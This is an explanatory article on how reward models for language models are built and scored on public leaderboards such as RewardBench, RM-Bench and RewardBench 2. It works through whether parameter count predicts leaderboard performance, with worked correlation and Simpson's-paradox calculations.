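# Parameter count and performance on public reward model leaderboards

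## Reward models and how public leaderboards score them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and usually returns a single number, which is higher for better answers. Developers train it on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. People, or language models used in their place, compare the two answers and choose the better one. After training on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

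Public leaderboards rank reward models by how often they give the best answer the highest score. The first was *RewardBench* (2024), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. It opened with more than 30 models, ranging from 400 million to 70 billion parameters.

Developers use reward models mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model (the policy model) writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) also describes a mixture of the two, rejection sampling, in which developers train on the top-scoring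 answers. In all of these uses, scoring errors affect the answers that people eventually read.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model, the base model, which has often already been trained to follow instructions. The base model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Normally it uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to make it produce a score instead. Developers add a linear layer that takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer, multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, so almost everything the reward model can detect in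 an answer depends on the base model's billions of weights, which training also adjusts.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

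$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39, $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

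For a preference pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the answer that scored 2.0 is labeled as the chosen one, the loss is about 0.31. If the other answer is labeled as chosen, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder in the opposite direction. Mislabeled pairs that the model had ranked correctly therefore change its weights the most.

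Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models have no common scale. Leaderboards avoid this problem by checking only whether the chosen answer scores higher. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10.

### Scalar, generative and implicit rewards

The model just described is a scalar reward model, because it outputs one number. It scores each answer separately, in a single pass through the network.

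A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It receives instructions for judging, the prompt and usually both answers, then writes a short assessment followed by a verdict such as "A", "B" or a tie. Any capable chat model can do this without further training, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Researchers also train models specifically for judging. *RM-R1* (2025) presents one that reasons in text before it decides. The order in which the two answers appear can change a generative model's verdict, a problem that scalar models do not have.

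The third type comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy model on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. A DPO-trained model still contains an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the trained model assigns to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigned before that training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The answer with the larger ratio of trained to starting probability therefore gets the higher score. Many of the early leaderboard entries were DPO models because developers had already released many of them as chatbots.

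### What size might buy, and what it costs

A model's parameter count is the number of its trained weights, so an "8B" model has about 8 billion. The count measures capacity, but not how long the model trained, what text it trained on, or how good the preference pairs were.

Larger reward models could plausibly judge better because, as Malik and colleagues point out, they start from stronger base models, which know more and reason better. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *JudgeBench* that a model that struggles to answer a hard question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If judging draws on the same abilities as answering, and those abilities grow with size, judging accuracy should also grow with size.

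Even if the argument is right, the advantage of size should vary with what a benchmark contains. Checking a step in a calculus problem requires some calculus, but telling a refusal from instructions for making a weapon requires much less knowledge, so a small model may do it as well as a large one.

Larger reward models need more memory and computing time. At two bytes per weight, an 8B model occupies about 16 gigabytes of memory and a 70B model about 140, more than a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 processor can hold. Malik and colleagues needed 64 H100 hours for each pass through the training data with an 8B reward model, and 1,280 H100 hours to train each 70B model. Running their benchmark took around 8 minutes for an average 8B model and 30 minutes for an average 70B one. In RLHF, the extra computation recurs throughout training because the reward model has to score every answer the policy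 model writes.

### RewardBench

The most direct test of a reward model is to run RLHF with it and measure how good the resulting policy model is. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the ultimate test but find it prohibitively expensive. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues used 16 GPUs for two days. Leaderboards instead use a set of prompts whose better answer is already known, and they report benchmark accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores that answer highest.

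Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of old preference datasets. Annotators disagree so often in those datasets that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%, according to *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024). Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 pairs of answers with a checkable reason for each label, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the rejected answer. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer to the same prompt, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

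The pairs fall into four main sections:

- **Chat** (358 pairs) sets good answers to open-ended requests against clearly weaker ones. Many pairs match a strong model with a weak one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo with the early 7B model Alpaca.
- **Chat Hard** (456 pairs) consists largely of trick cases. In many of them, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- **Safety** (740 pairs) tests refusals in both directions. For 490 prompts the chosen answer refuses; for the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the chosen answer helps.
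- **Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) has 447 mathematics problems, which pair a reference solution with a faulty one, and 984 programming tasks in six languages, which pair working code with buggy code.

The overall score is an average of section scores. Lambert and colleagues weight mathematics and code equally within the Reasoning section, regardless of how many pairs each has. One Chat pair therefore affects the total about two and a half times as much as one mathematics pair, and more than five times as much as one code pair. They also add a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contains the older preference test sets, and give it half weight because it is noisy.

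RewardBench became the standard test, and developers have since raised scores on it close to the maximum. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes this but still uses the benchmark.

### RM-Bench

When a strong model writes the chosen answers and a weak one writes the rejected answers, a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to remove that shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers for about four in five items. For the other 284, which have genuinely harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training wrote the harmful reply.

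The researchers' method for producing wrong answers that resemble right ones varied by domain. For chat, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem, then used known solutions and unit tests to find one correct and one incorrect answer. The finished set has 1,327 items, with 129 on chat, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on code.

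Each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each version of the chosen answer is compared with each version of the rejected one, which makes nine comparisons per item.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
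| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in the hard comparisons this is reversed. The benchmark reports accuracy for the easy, normal and hard levels, along with their average, and chance is 50% at every level. A reward model that scored answers only by length and formatting would get 100% on easy, 0% on hard and something near 50% on normal. Its average would be close to chance, but the separate accuracies would show that it wasn't guessing.

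Correct and incorrect answers can differ by a single word. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the correct answer is a one-sentence explanation that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8B reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. With an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

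### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues at Ai2 released in 2025, changes the prompts and format of the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team compared the prompts with twenty widely used language model tests and found no overlap. Avoiding reused prompts matters because a developer may have trained on a public prompt without knowing it would reappear in a benchmark.

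Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with four answers, one correct and three incorrect, and the reward model gets credit only if the correct one scores highest. Guessing therefore yields 25%. A reward model that won 90% of its pairwise comparisons would get credit on only 73% of these prompts if its errors were independent.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | How the team checked the labels |
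|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small and deep in the text | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an explicit constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Automatic verifiers, then by hand |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote over sampled answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They mishandle a risky request, for example by explaining how to build a tattoo gun at home | Written rubrics, then by hand |
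| Focus | 495 | They address a slightly altered question | Checks of the method, not of each item |
| Ties | 102 | Plainly incorrect, next to several correct answers | By hand |

Ties needs its own scoring rule because its prompts can have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and there is no good reason for a reward model to rate red far above green. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.8 for green and 1.0 for brown would satisfy both conditions. Scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0 would satisfy only the first, because the gap between red and green (3.0) is wider than the gap between green and brown (1.0).

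The final score is the average of the six domain scores, weighted equally regardless of domain size. Precise instruction following has only 160 prompts but makes up a sixth of the total, so a single prompt there moves a model's overall score by about a tenth of a point. A gap of a few tenths between two models can therefore come from a few prompts in that domain.

Generative models have to be tested somewhat differently. Malik and colleagues tried two procedures on each model. In one, they showed it all four answers and asked it to pick the best. In the other, they asked it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and gave partial credit when several answers tied for the top rating. The leaderboard table reports the higher result, a small advantage that scalar models do not get.

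### PPE, RMB and JudgeBench

Research on reward model size often uses three further benchmarks. One is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from Frick and colleagues, which combines 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers with 2,555 prompts from five tests that a program can grade. Each of those 2,555 prompts has 32 sampled answers, so PPE can measure best-of-N selection as well as pairwise accuracy.

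*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from real user prompts in 49 helpfulness and harmlessness scenarios. It has more than 18,000 answer pairs labeled by GPT-4. It also has a best-of-N portion, in which a reward model must score the winning answer above every losing answer on its list.

The original JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a generative judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests on RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench, and also uses a second JudgeBench set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

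All of these benchmarks test small and large reward models on the same questions. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer often match or beat models with 70 billion or more, although rankings should follow parameter count fairly closely if larger base models bring more knowledge and better reasoning to the task. Good preference data might make up for a smaller base model, or the benchmarks might not measure what the larger one adds.

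## What the leaderboards show about size

Large models led the first public ranking of reward models in March 2024. An 8B model had passed them by June, larger models later retook first place, and in 2025 another 8B model went ahead. The 2024 scores are now outdated because developers have since moved to better base models and preference data, but they still show how much besides size changed each time a new model took the lead.

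### 2024: an early lead for large models

Starling-RM-34B, which Berkeley's Starling team had trained from a 34B chat model, ranked first when Ai2 launched RewardBench. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a chatbot that Ai2 scored through its implicit DPO reward, ranked second. Two versions of Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, ranked third and fifth. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, in fourth place, was the only small model in the top five.

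Lambert and colleagues revised their paper three months later, in June 2024. ArmoRM, an 8B model, was now first in the table with 89.0, while Starling-RM-34B had dropped to fifth with 81.4 and Tulu 2 DPO 70B to tenth with 76.1. Seven of the nine models above Tulu had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lambert and colleagues still called scale "a crucial property" and gave the Starling and Tulu models as examples.

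ArmoRM scored almost 13 points higher than Tulu, the best 70B model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. ArmoRM was built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu on the older Llama 2 70B. ArmoRM was also trained as a reward model, whereas Tulu was a chatbot trained with DPO. They scored about the same on the easy Chat section (96.9 and 97.5), and the gap came mostly from Reasoning (97.3 against 74.1) and Chat Hard (76.8 against 60.5). Lambert and colleagues noticed that only large models and models built on Llama 3 did well on those two sections, so a newer base model seems to have given an 8B model abilities that previously required a much bigger one.

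But a newer base model was not enough by itself. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Lambert and colleagues prompted to act as a judge without any reward training, scored 75.4. The table had no reward-trained 70B model with a Llama 3 base to compare with ArmoRM.

RM-Bench, published by Liu and colleagues in October 2024, produced a much closer result. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first with 70.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than forty times as large, ranked third with 69.5. The 8B model led because of the safety domain, where it scored 95.7 against Nemotron's 87.5. Across chat, mathematics and code, Nemotron averaged 63.5 and the Skywork model 61.5. Style also affected Nemotron's accuracy much less. On the hard comparisons, Nemotron scored 56.1 and the Skywork model 46.6, which is below chance.

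A gap of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, because the same model can score quite differently when another team runs the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group at the company Skywork AI, reported 71.8 for the same 8B model and 72.1 for the 20B InternLM2 reward model, which had scored 68.3 in the original RM-Bench table. The 8B and 340B models are best regarded as tied overall, with different strengths.

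Two 70B reward models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series scored 63.0 and 62.8 on RM-Bench, behind five 7B models. Both use Llama 2 as their base, so they are another example, as in the June table, of a reward model with an old 70B base scoring below one with a recent small base.

Larger models then regained the lead on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a 2024 release, scored 95.1, and a 27B model derived from Google's Gemma 2 scored 95.0. The best 8B models of that generation scored no higher than 93.1. Small models therefore never led the leaderboards consistently, although it was easy to find individual small models that outscored larger ones.

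### 2025 and 2026: Skywork-Reward-V2 and after

The most striking small-model results come from Skywork AI's second series, Skywork-Reward-V2, which has eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The company trained them on 26 million preference pairs that human annotators and language models had filtered and relabeled. For one experimental 8B version, it also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

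In the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, placed first with a score of 84.1. Two generative judges from Contextual AI, the LMUnit models with 72 and 70 billion parameters, followed with 82.1 and 80.5. Proprietary chat models used as judges scored lower, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5.

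Liu and colleagues averaged scores over seven benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM, the best earlier open 70B model with a score on all seven.

The domain scores on RewardBench 2 show where the small models gained and lost.

| Domain | Skywork-V2 8B | LMUnit 72B | Skywork-V2 1.7B | INF-ORM 70B |
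|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 65.8 | 74.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| **Overall** | **84.1** | **82.1** | **68.3** | **76.5** |

The first-place 8B model's two-point lead over the 72B LMUnit comes almost entirely from precise instruction following. It got 19 more of the 160 prompts right in that domain, which adds 2.0 points to its overall lead. Its gains and losses in the other five domains nearly cancel out, and LMUnit is ahead in Factuality and Ties.

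The 1.7B model beats the 70B INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks, by as much as 7.6 points on RMB. It loses by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2. About three quarters of the RewardBench 2 loss comes from Ties, the domain with several correct answers per prompt. Whether the 1.7B model beats the 70B model on average therefore depends on which benchmarks are included. The 70B model would be clearly ahead if only RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were averaged.

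In both pairs, the larger model scores higher on Factuality, and the smaller one scores higher on Math and instruction following. This fits the expectation that size helps most on tests that require knowledge, but the comparison is loose because the models differ in training data and LMUnit is a generative judge.

In the top 16 of the RewardBench 2 table, every model known to have 8 billion parameters or fewer comes from one developer's series, Skywork-V2. The best small model from another developer, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, is 17th with a score of 73.9, behind a 27B scalar model at 76.7 and INF-ORM at 76.5. Without the Skywork-V2 models, a reader would probably conclude from the table that larger reward models do somewhat better.

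On JudgeBench, the 8B model scored 80.0, behind OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering and scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's parameter count, so the two models can't be compared by size.

More small models have appeared since. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained 4B and 8B reward models without preference pairs. It took 186,000 examples from real chatbot conversations and used each user's next message as a sign of how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. An answer gets a low rating if the user points out an error, for instance, and a high one if the user thanks the chatbot.

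Peng and colleagues write that their models surpass much larger 70B reward models. Their own results are more mixed than that.

| Benchmark | WildReward 8B | INF-ORM 70B | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
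| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 65.8 |

WildReward 8B scores far higher than both 70B models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and slightly higher on PPE's correctness tests. It trails both by about eight points or more on RewardBench and on RM-Bench's easy comparisons. These results best support the claim that the 8B model is much better at resisting misleading style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong, so the training signal penalizes such answers.

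The 8B Skywork model still ranked first on RewardBench 2 in the version of the paper current in April 2026. The proprietary judges in that ranking date from 2025, and much stronger chat models have come out since, so the ranking doesn't show how the 8B model would compare with the best judges of late 2026.

### Working out a size correlation

The correlation between size and score measures how strongly the two go together across all models, which single cases of a small model beating a larger one can't show. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested 24 earlier scalar reward models on the same seven benchmarks, so the correlation can be calculated for that group. Going by the sizes in their names, the models range from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters.

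Let $x_i$ be the base-10 logarithm of model $i$'s size in billions, and $y_i$ its score. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ as the averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Using the logarithm of parameter count makes every tenfold increase count equally, so going from 2B to 20B is as big a step as going from 7B to 70B.

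For the 24 models, the average of $x$ is 1.05, which corresponds to about 11 billion parameters, and the average seven-benchmark score is 67.7. Each model adds one product to the top of the fraction. INF-ORM is larger than average by 0.79 on the logarithmic scale and better than average by 6.1 points, so it adds about 4.8. Starling-RM-34B is larger than average by 0.48 but worse by 3.5 points, so it subtracts 1.7. The 24 products sum to 17.81. The two sums under the square root are 3.72 for size and 231.7 for score, which gives

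$$r = \frac{17.81}{\sqrt{3.72 \times 231.7}} \approx 0.61.$$

The correlation is moderate. Its square is 0.37, so a straight line through the points accounts for just over a third of the variation in scores. The line rises by 4.8 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count.

The correlation depends heavily on one model. InternLM2's 1.8B reward model is the smallest of the 24 and has by far the lowest average, 58.8. It alone contributes 7.1 of the 17.81, and without it the correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.49.

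Rank appears to follow size more closely at the top of the ranking than across the whole. The ten earlier models with the highest averages are ordered exactly by size: two 70B models, then three 27B models, then five 8B models. Most of these ten are original Skywork reward models or derivatives that reuse Skywork's models or data. When the training data are similar, then, rank follows size quite closely, although the differences in score are small. The best 8B model in the group averages 70.1 and the best 70B model 73.8.

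Single benchmarks give lower correlations than the average does, and adding the eight Skywork-V2 models changes the picture completely.

| Scores used | 24 earlier models | 8 Skywork-V2 models | All 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| RM-Bench | 0.37 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Seven-benchmark average | 0.61 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

On the seven-benchmark average, the correlation between parameter count and score is 0.61 among the earlier models and 0.89 among the Skywork-V2 models (0.99 for the four that use Qwen3 as their base). The correlation disappears when the two groups are combined, and on RM-Bench it becomes slightly negative.

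### Simpson's paradox

The Skywork-V2 models are smaller than the earlier ones and score higher for reasons other than their size. Pooling the two groups can therefore hide or reverse a relationship between size and score that holds within each group, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

The arithmetic shows exactly how the cancellation works. The top of the fraction for all 32 models splits into three parts: one from the differences among the earlier models, one from the differences among the Skywork-V2 models, and one from the difference between the two groups' averages. With $n_1 = 24$ and $n_2 = 8$, the third part is

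$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}(\bar x_1 - \bar x_2)(\bar y_1 - \bar y_2) = 6 \times (1.051 - 0.475) \times (67.7 - 78.4) \approx -36.9.$$

The averages of $x$ correspond to about 11 billion parameters for the earlier models and 3 billion for Skywork-V2. The earlier models contribute 17.81 to the total and the Skywork-V2 models contribute 16.75. The between-group part, −36.85 before rounding, slightly outweighs them, so the total is −2.29. Dividing this by the spread of sizes and scores gives the −0.03 in the table.

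Measuring each model against its own group's averages also removes the difference between the groups, and the correlation across all 32 models is then 0.69. Size therefore appears irrelevant in these scores unless one accounts for who trained each model and on what data, in which case it appears to matter a good deal.

For most purposes 0.69 is the more informative number, because the pooled figure mixes the effect of size with the effect of a budget decision. Liu and colleagues trained no models above 8B because of the cost of training and the practicality of running larger models, though they cite Malik and colleagues' finding that 70B base models bring greater gains. As a result, the pooled correlation reflects the fact that the best training data in the sample went only into small models.

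Skywork's first reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.1, and its second-generation model with the same base averaged 85.8. This 15.7-point difference is more than three times what the line through the earlier models predicts for a tenfold increase in size. Size can affect scores but matter less than the other differences between two leaderboard entries.

### What these correlations cannot show

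Even the within-group correlations come from models that developers happened to release, not a set designed to test size. The first difficulty is that the models are closely related. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. In the sample of 24, all ten 8B models are based on a version of Llama 3. Four of the eight models above 8B are two versions of Skywork's 27B Gemma model and two variants of it by other developers.

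A reward model's base model affects its judgments as well as its leaderboard score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading RewardBench models, all derived from Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models tended to favor words about love and relationships. This difference persisted when the researchers trained models on both bases with identical preference data. They also cite earlier work in which the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently two reward models rank tokens.

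Ten models from one base therefore count as fewer than ten independent observations. If the 24 models were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.61 would be 0.27 to 0.81. The interval for RM-Bench's 0.37 would be −0.04 to 0.67, which includes zero. Many of the models share ancestors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Large models are also scarce. Fourteen of the 24 models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only three have more than 30 billion (Starling-RM-34B and two 70B models). Starling came out in early 2024, before the base models that most of its competitors use, and its low average of 64.2 pulls the correlation down. Adding one more large model can change the result noticeably. Nemotron-340B-Reward is not among the 24, but Liu and colleagues report an RM-Bench score of 69.5 for it, and including it lowers the RM-Bench correlation from 0.37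 to 0.29.

Developers also choose which of their models to submit, and they can train more small models to choose from because each costs less. At the costs Malik and colleagues reported, a team could train an 8B reward model twenty times, with one pass through the data each time, for the cost of training one 70B model. It could vary the settings each time and publish only the best result. If scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs would on average score 1.9 points above a typical run, an advantage that a team with a single 70B run would not have.

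Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their own study, did most of their tuning on an 8B base model, and ran only the most successful settings at 70B. They disclosed this, but leaderboard entries normally don't show how many attempts came before them. Picking the best result from more attempts at small sizes makes small models look better relative to large ones. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because a team that can afford to train a 70B model can probably also afford better preference data.

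Finally, the leaderboards don't include the reward models that the largest AI companies train for their own chatbots. The Google, Anthropic and OpenAI entries are general-purpose chat models instructed to judge, and they can't be included in a correlation between size and score because the companies don't publish their parameter counts. Lambert and colleagues listed some private companies' reward models on the public RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper because outsiders could not reproduce the scores. If a company has found that a reward model with several hundred billion parameters is worth its cost, the public rankings would not show it.

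## Experiments that vary only the number of parameters

A cleaner way to measure the effect of size is to train reward models on the same preference pairs, with the same method, from base models of different sizes in one family. In most of these experiments, the larger model scores higher. The gains are large up to about 8 billion parameters and much smaller after that.

These experiments cover different size ranges, so it helps to convert each result into a gain per tenfold increase in size. If a model with $N_1$ parameters scores $s_1$ and a larger one with $N_2$ parameters scores $s_2$, the gain is

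$$g = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}.$$

Going from 7B to 70B is one tenfold increase, so $g$ is the difference between the two scores. A doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a gain of 1.5 points from a doubling gives a $g$ of 5.0. Short steps also magnify noise, so an error of one point over a doubling changes $g$ by 3.3. None of the series below has more than six sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable scaling law, so the gains are averages over the range tested and not forecasts beyond it.

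Even a well-run series holds only the reward training fixed. The company that made the base models may have trained the larger one on more text or in a different way. These experiments therefore measure the benefit of choosing a larger base model from the same family, which is the choice that reward model developers face.

### Two DPO series from 2024

The RewardBench table that Lambert and colleagues published in June 2024 contained two families of DPO-trained chatbots at three sizes each.

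| Series | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 68.7 | 69.8 | 68.2 | −0.5 |

Tulu 2 is a better test than Qwen1.5 because Ai2 trained all three sizes on the same public data. Alibaba has not published the preference data for its three Qwen1.5 chatbots, so they may differ in more than size. Both series are now mainly of historical interest.

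### The 8B and 70B runs behind RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran a more direct test while building RewardBench 2. They trained scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on two sets of preference pairs. One had 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labeled for Ai2's Tulu 3 models, and the other had 80,000 that Skywork AI had selected from existing datasets. They trained three combinations of base model and data at both 8B and 70B parameters. One of the base models, Tulu 3 SFT, is Ai2's version of Llama 3.1 after supervised training on example answers but before preference training.

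| Base models | Preference data | 8B | 70B | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Both collections | 72.8 | 76.1 | 3.5 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu only | 63.5 | 66.2 | 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Both collections | 68.2 | 72.2 | 4.2 |

The 70B models had a disadvantage because the team did most of its tuning on the 8B models. For the 8B models, it tried three learning rates (which control how far each update moves the weights) and one to three passes through the data, then reported the best result.

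Training settings can change the score more than size does. With the Tulu data, the 8B Tulu model scored from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes. At the best learning rate, a second pass through the data raised its score by 3.5 points, more than the 2.7 points gained by moving to 70B. A 70B model with its own search over these settings might well have done better, so the gains in the table are probably underestimates.

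Two of the team's 8B Llama models had identical listed settings but scored a point apart, so chance also affects the scores. A gain of about three points in all three comparisons is unlikely to be luck, but the differences between gains of 2.9, 3.5 and 4.2 points mean little. Most of the improvement comes from the Ties domain, which accounts for about 60% of it in the Llama pair and nearly all of it in the Tulu pairs.

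The 70B Tulu model trained on both collections scored 72.2, still slightly below the 8B Llama Instruct model trained on the same pairs. Starting from a better chat model raised the score about as much as using nearly nine times as many parameters.

### From 0.6B to 8B

The Skywork-V2 models cover the smaller sizes. Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained them all on the same data, with the same batch size of 10,240 pairs per weight update. In early experiments they also adjusted the learning rate to each model's size, so the small models were not trained with settings chosen for a larger one.

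The four models based on Qwen3 averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 over the seven benchmarks as size rose from 0.6B to 8B. The three based on Llama averaged 72.3 at 1B, 77.1 at 3B and 85.8 at 8B.

| Step | Points gained | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 1.7B | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 4B | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama, 1B to 3B | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama, 3B to 8B | 8.7 | 20.4 |

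Over its whole range, the Qwen3 series gains 7.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and each step brings a smaller gain than the one before. The Llama series gains 14.9 points, and its gains appear to grow with size, but its last step also changes the base model from Llama 3.2, used for the 1B and 3B models, to Llama 3.1, used for the 8B model. The 3B Llama model scores about the same as the 4B Qwen3 model, whereas the 8B Llama model scores 6.5 points higher than the 8B Qwen3 model. Something other than parameter count must account for that lead, so the Qwen3 series is the better guide to the effect of size.

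On RM-Bench, the Qwen3 models improved mainly on the hard comparisons, in which the style of the responses is misleading. Accuracy on these rose from 54.8% at 0.6B parameters to 70.1% at 8B, while accuracy on the easy comparisons rose only from 90.3% to 91.9%.

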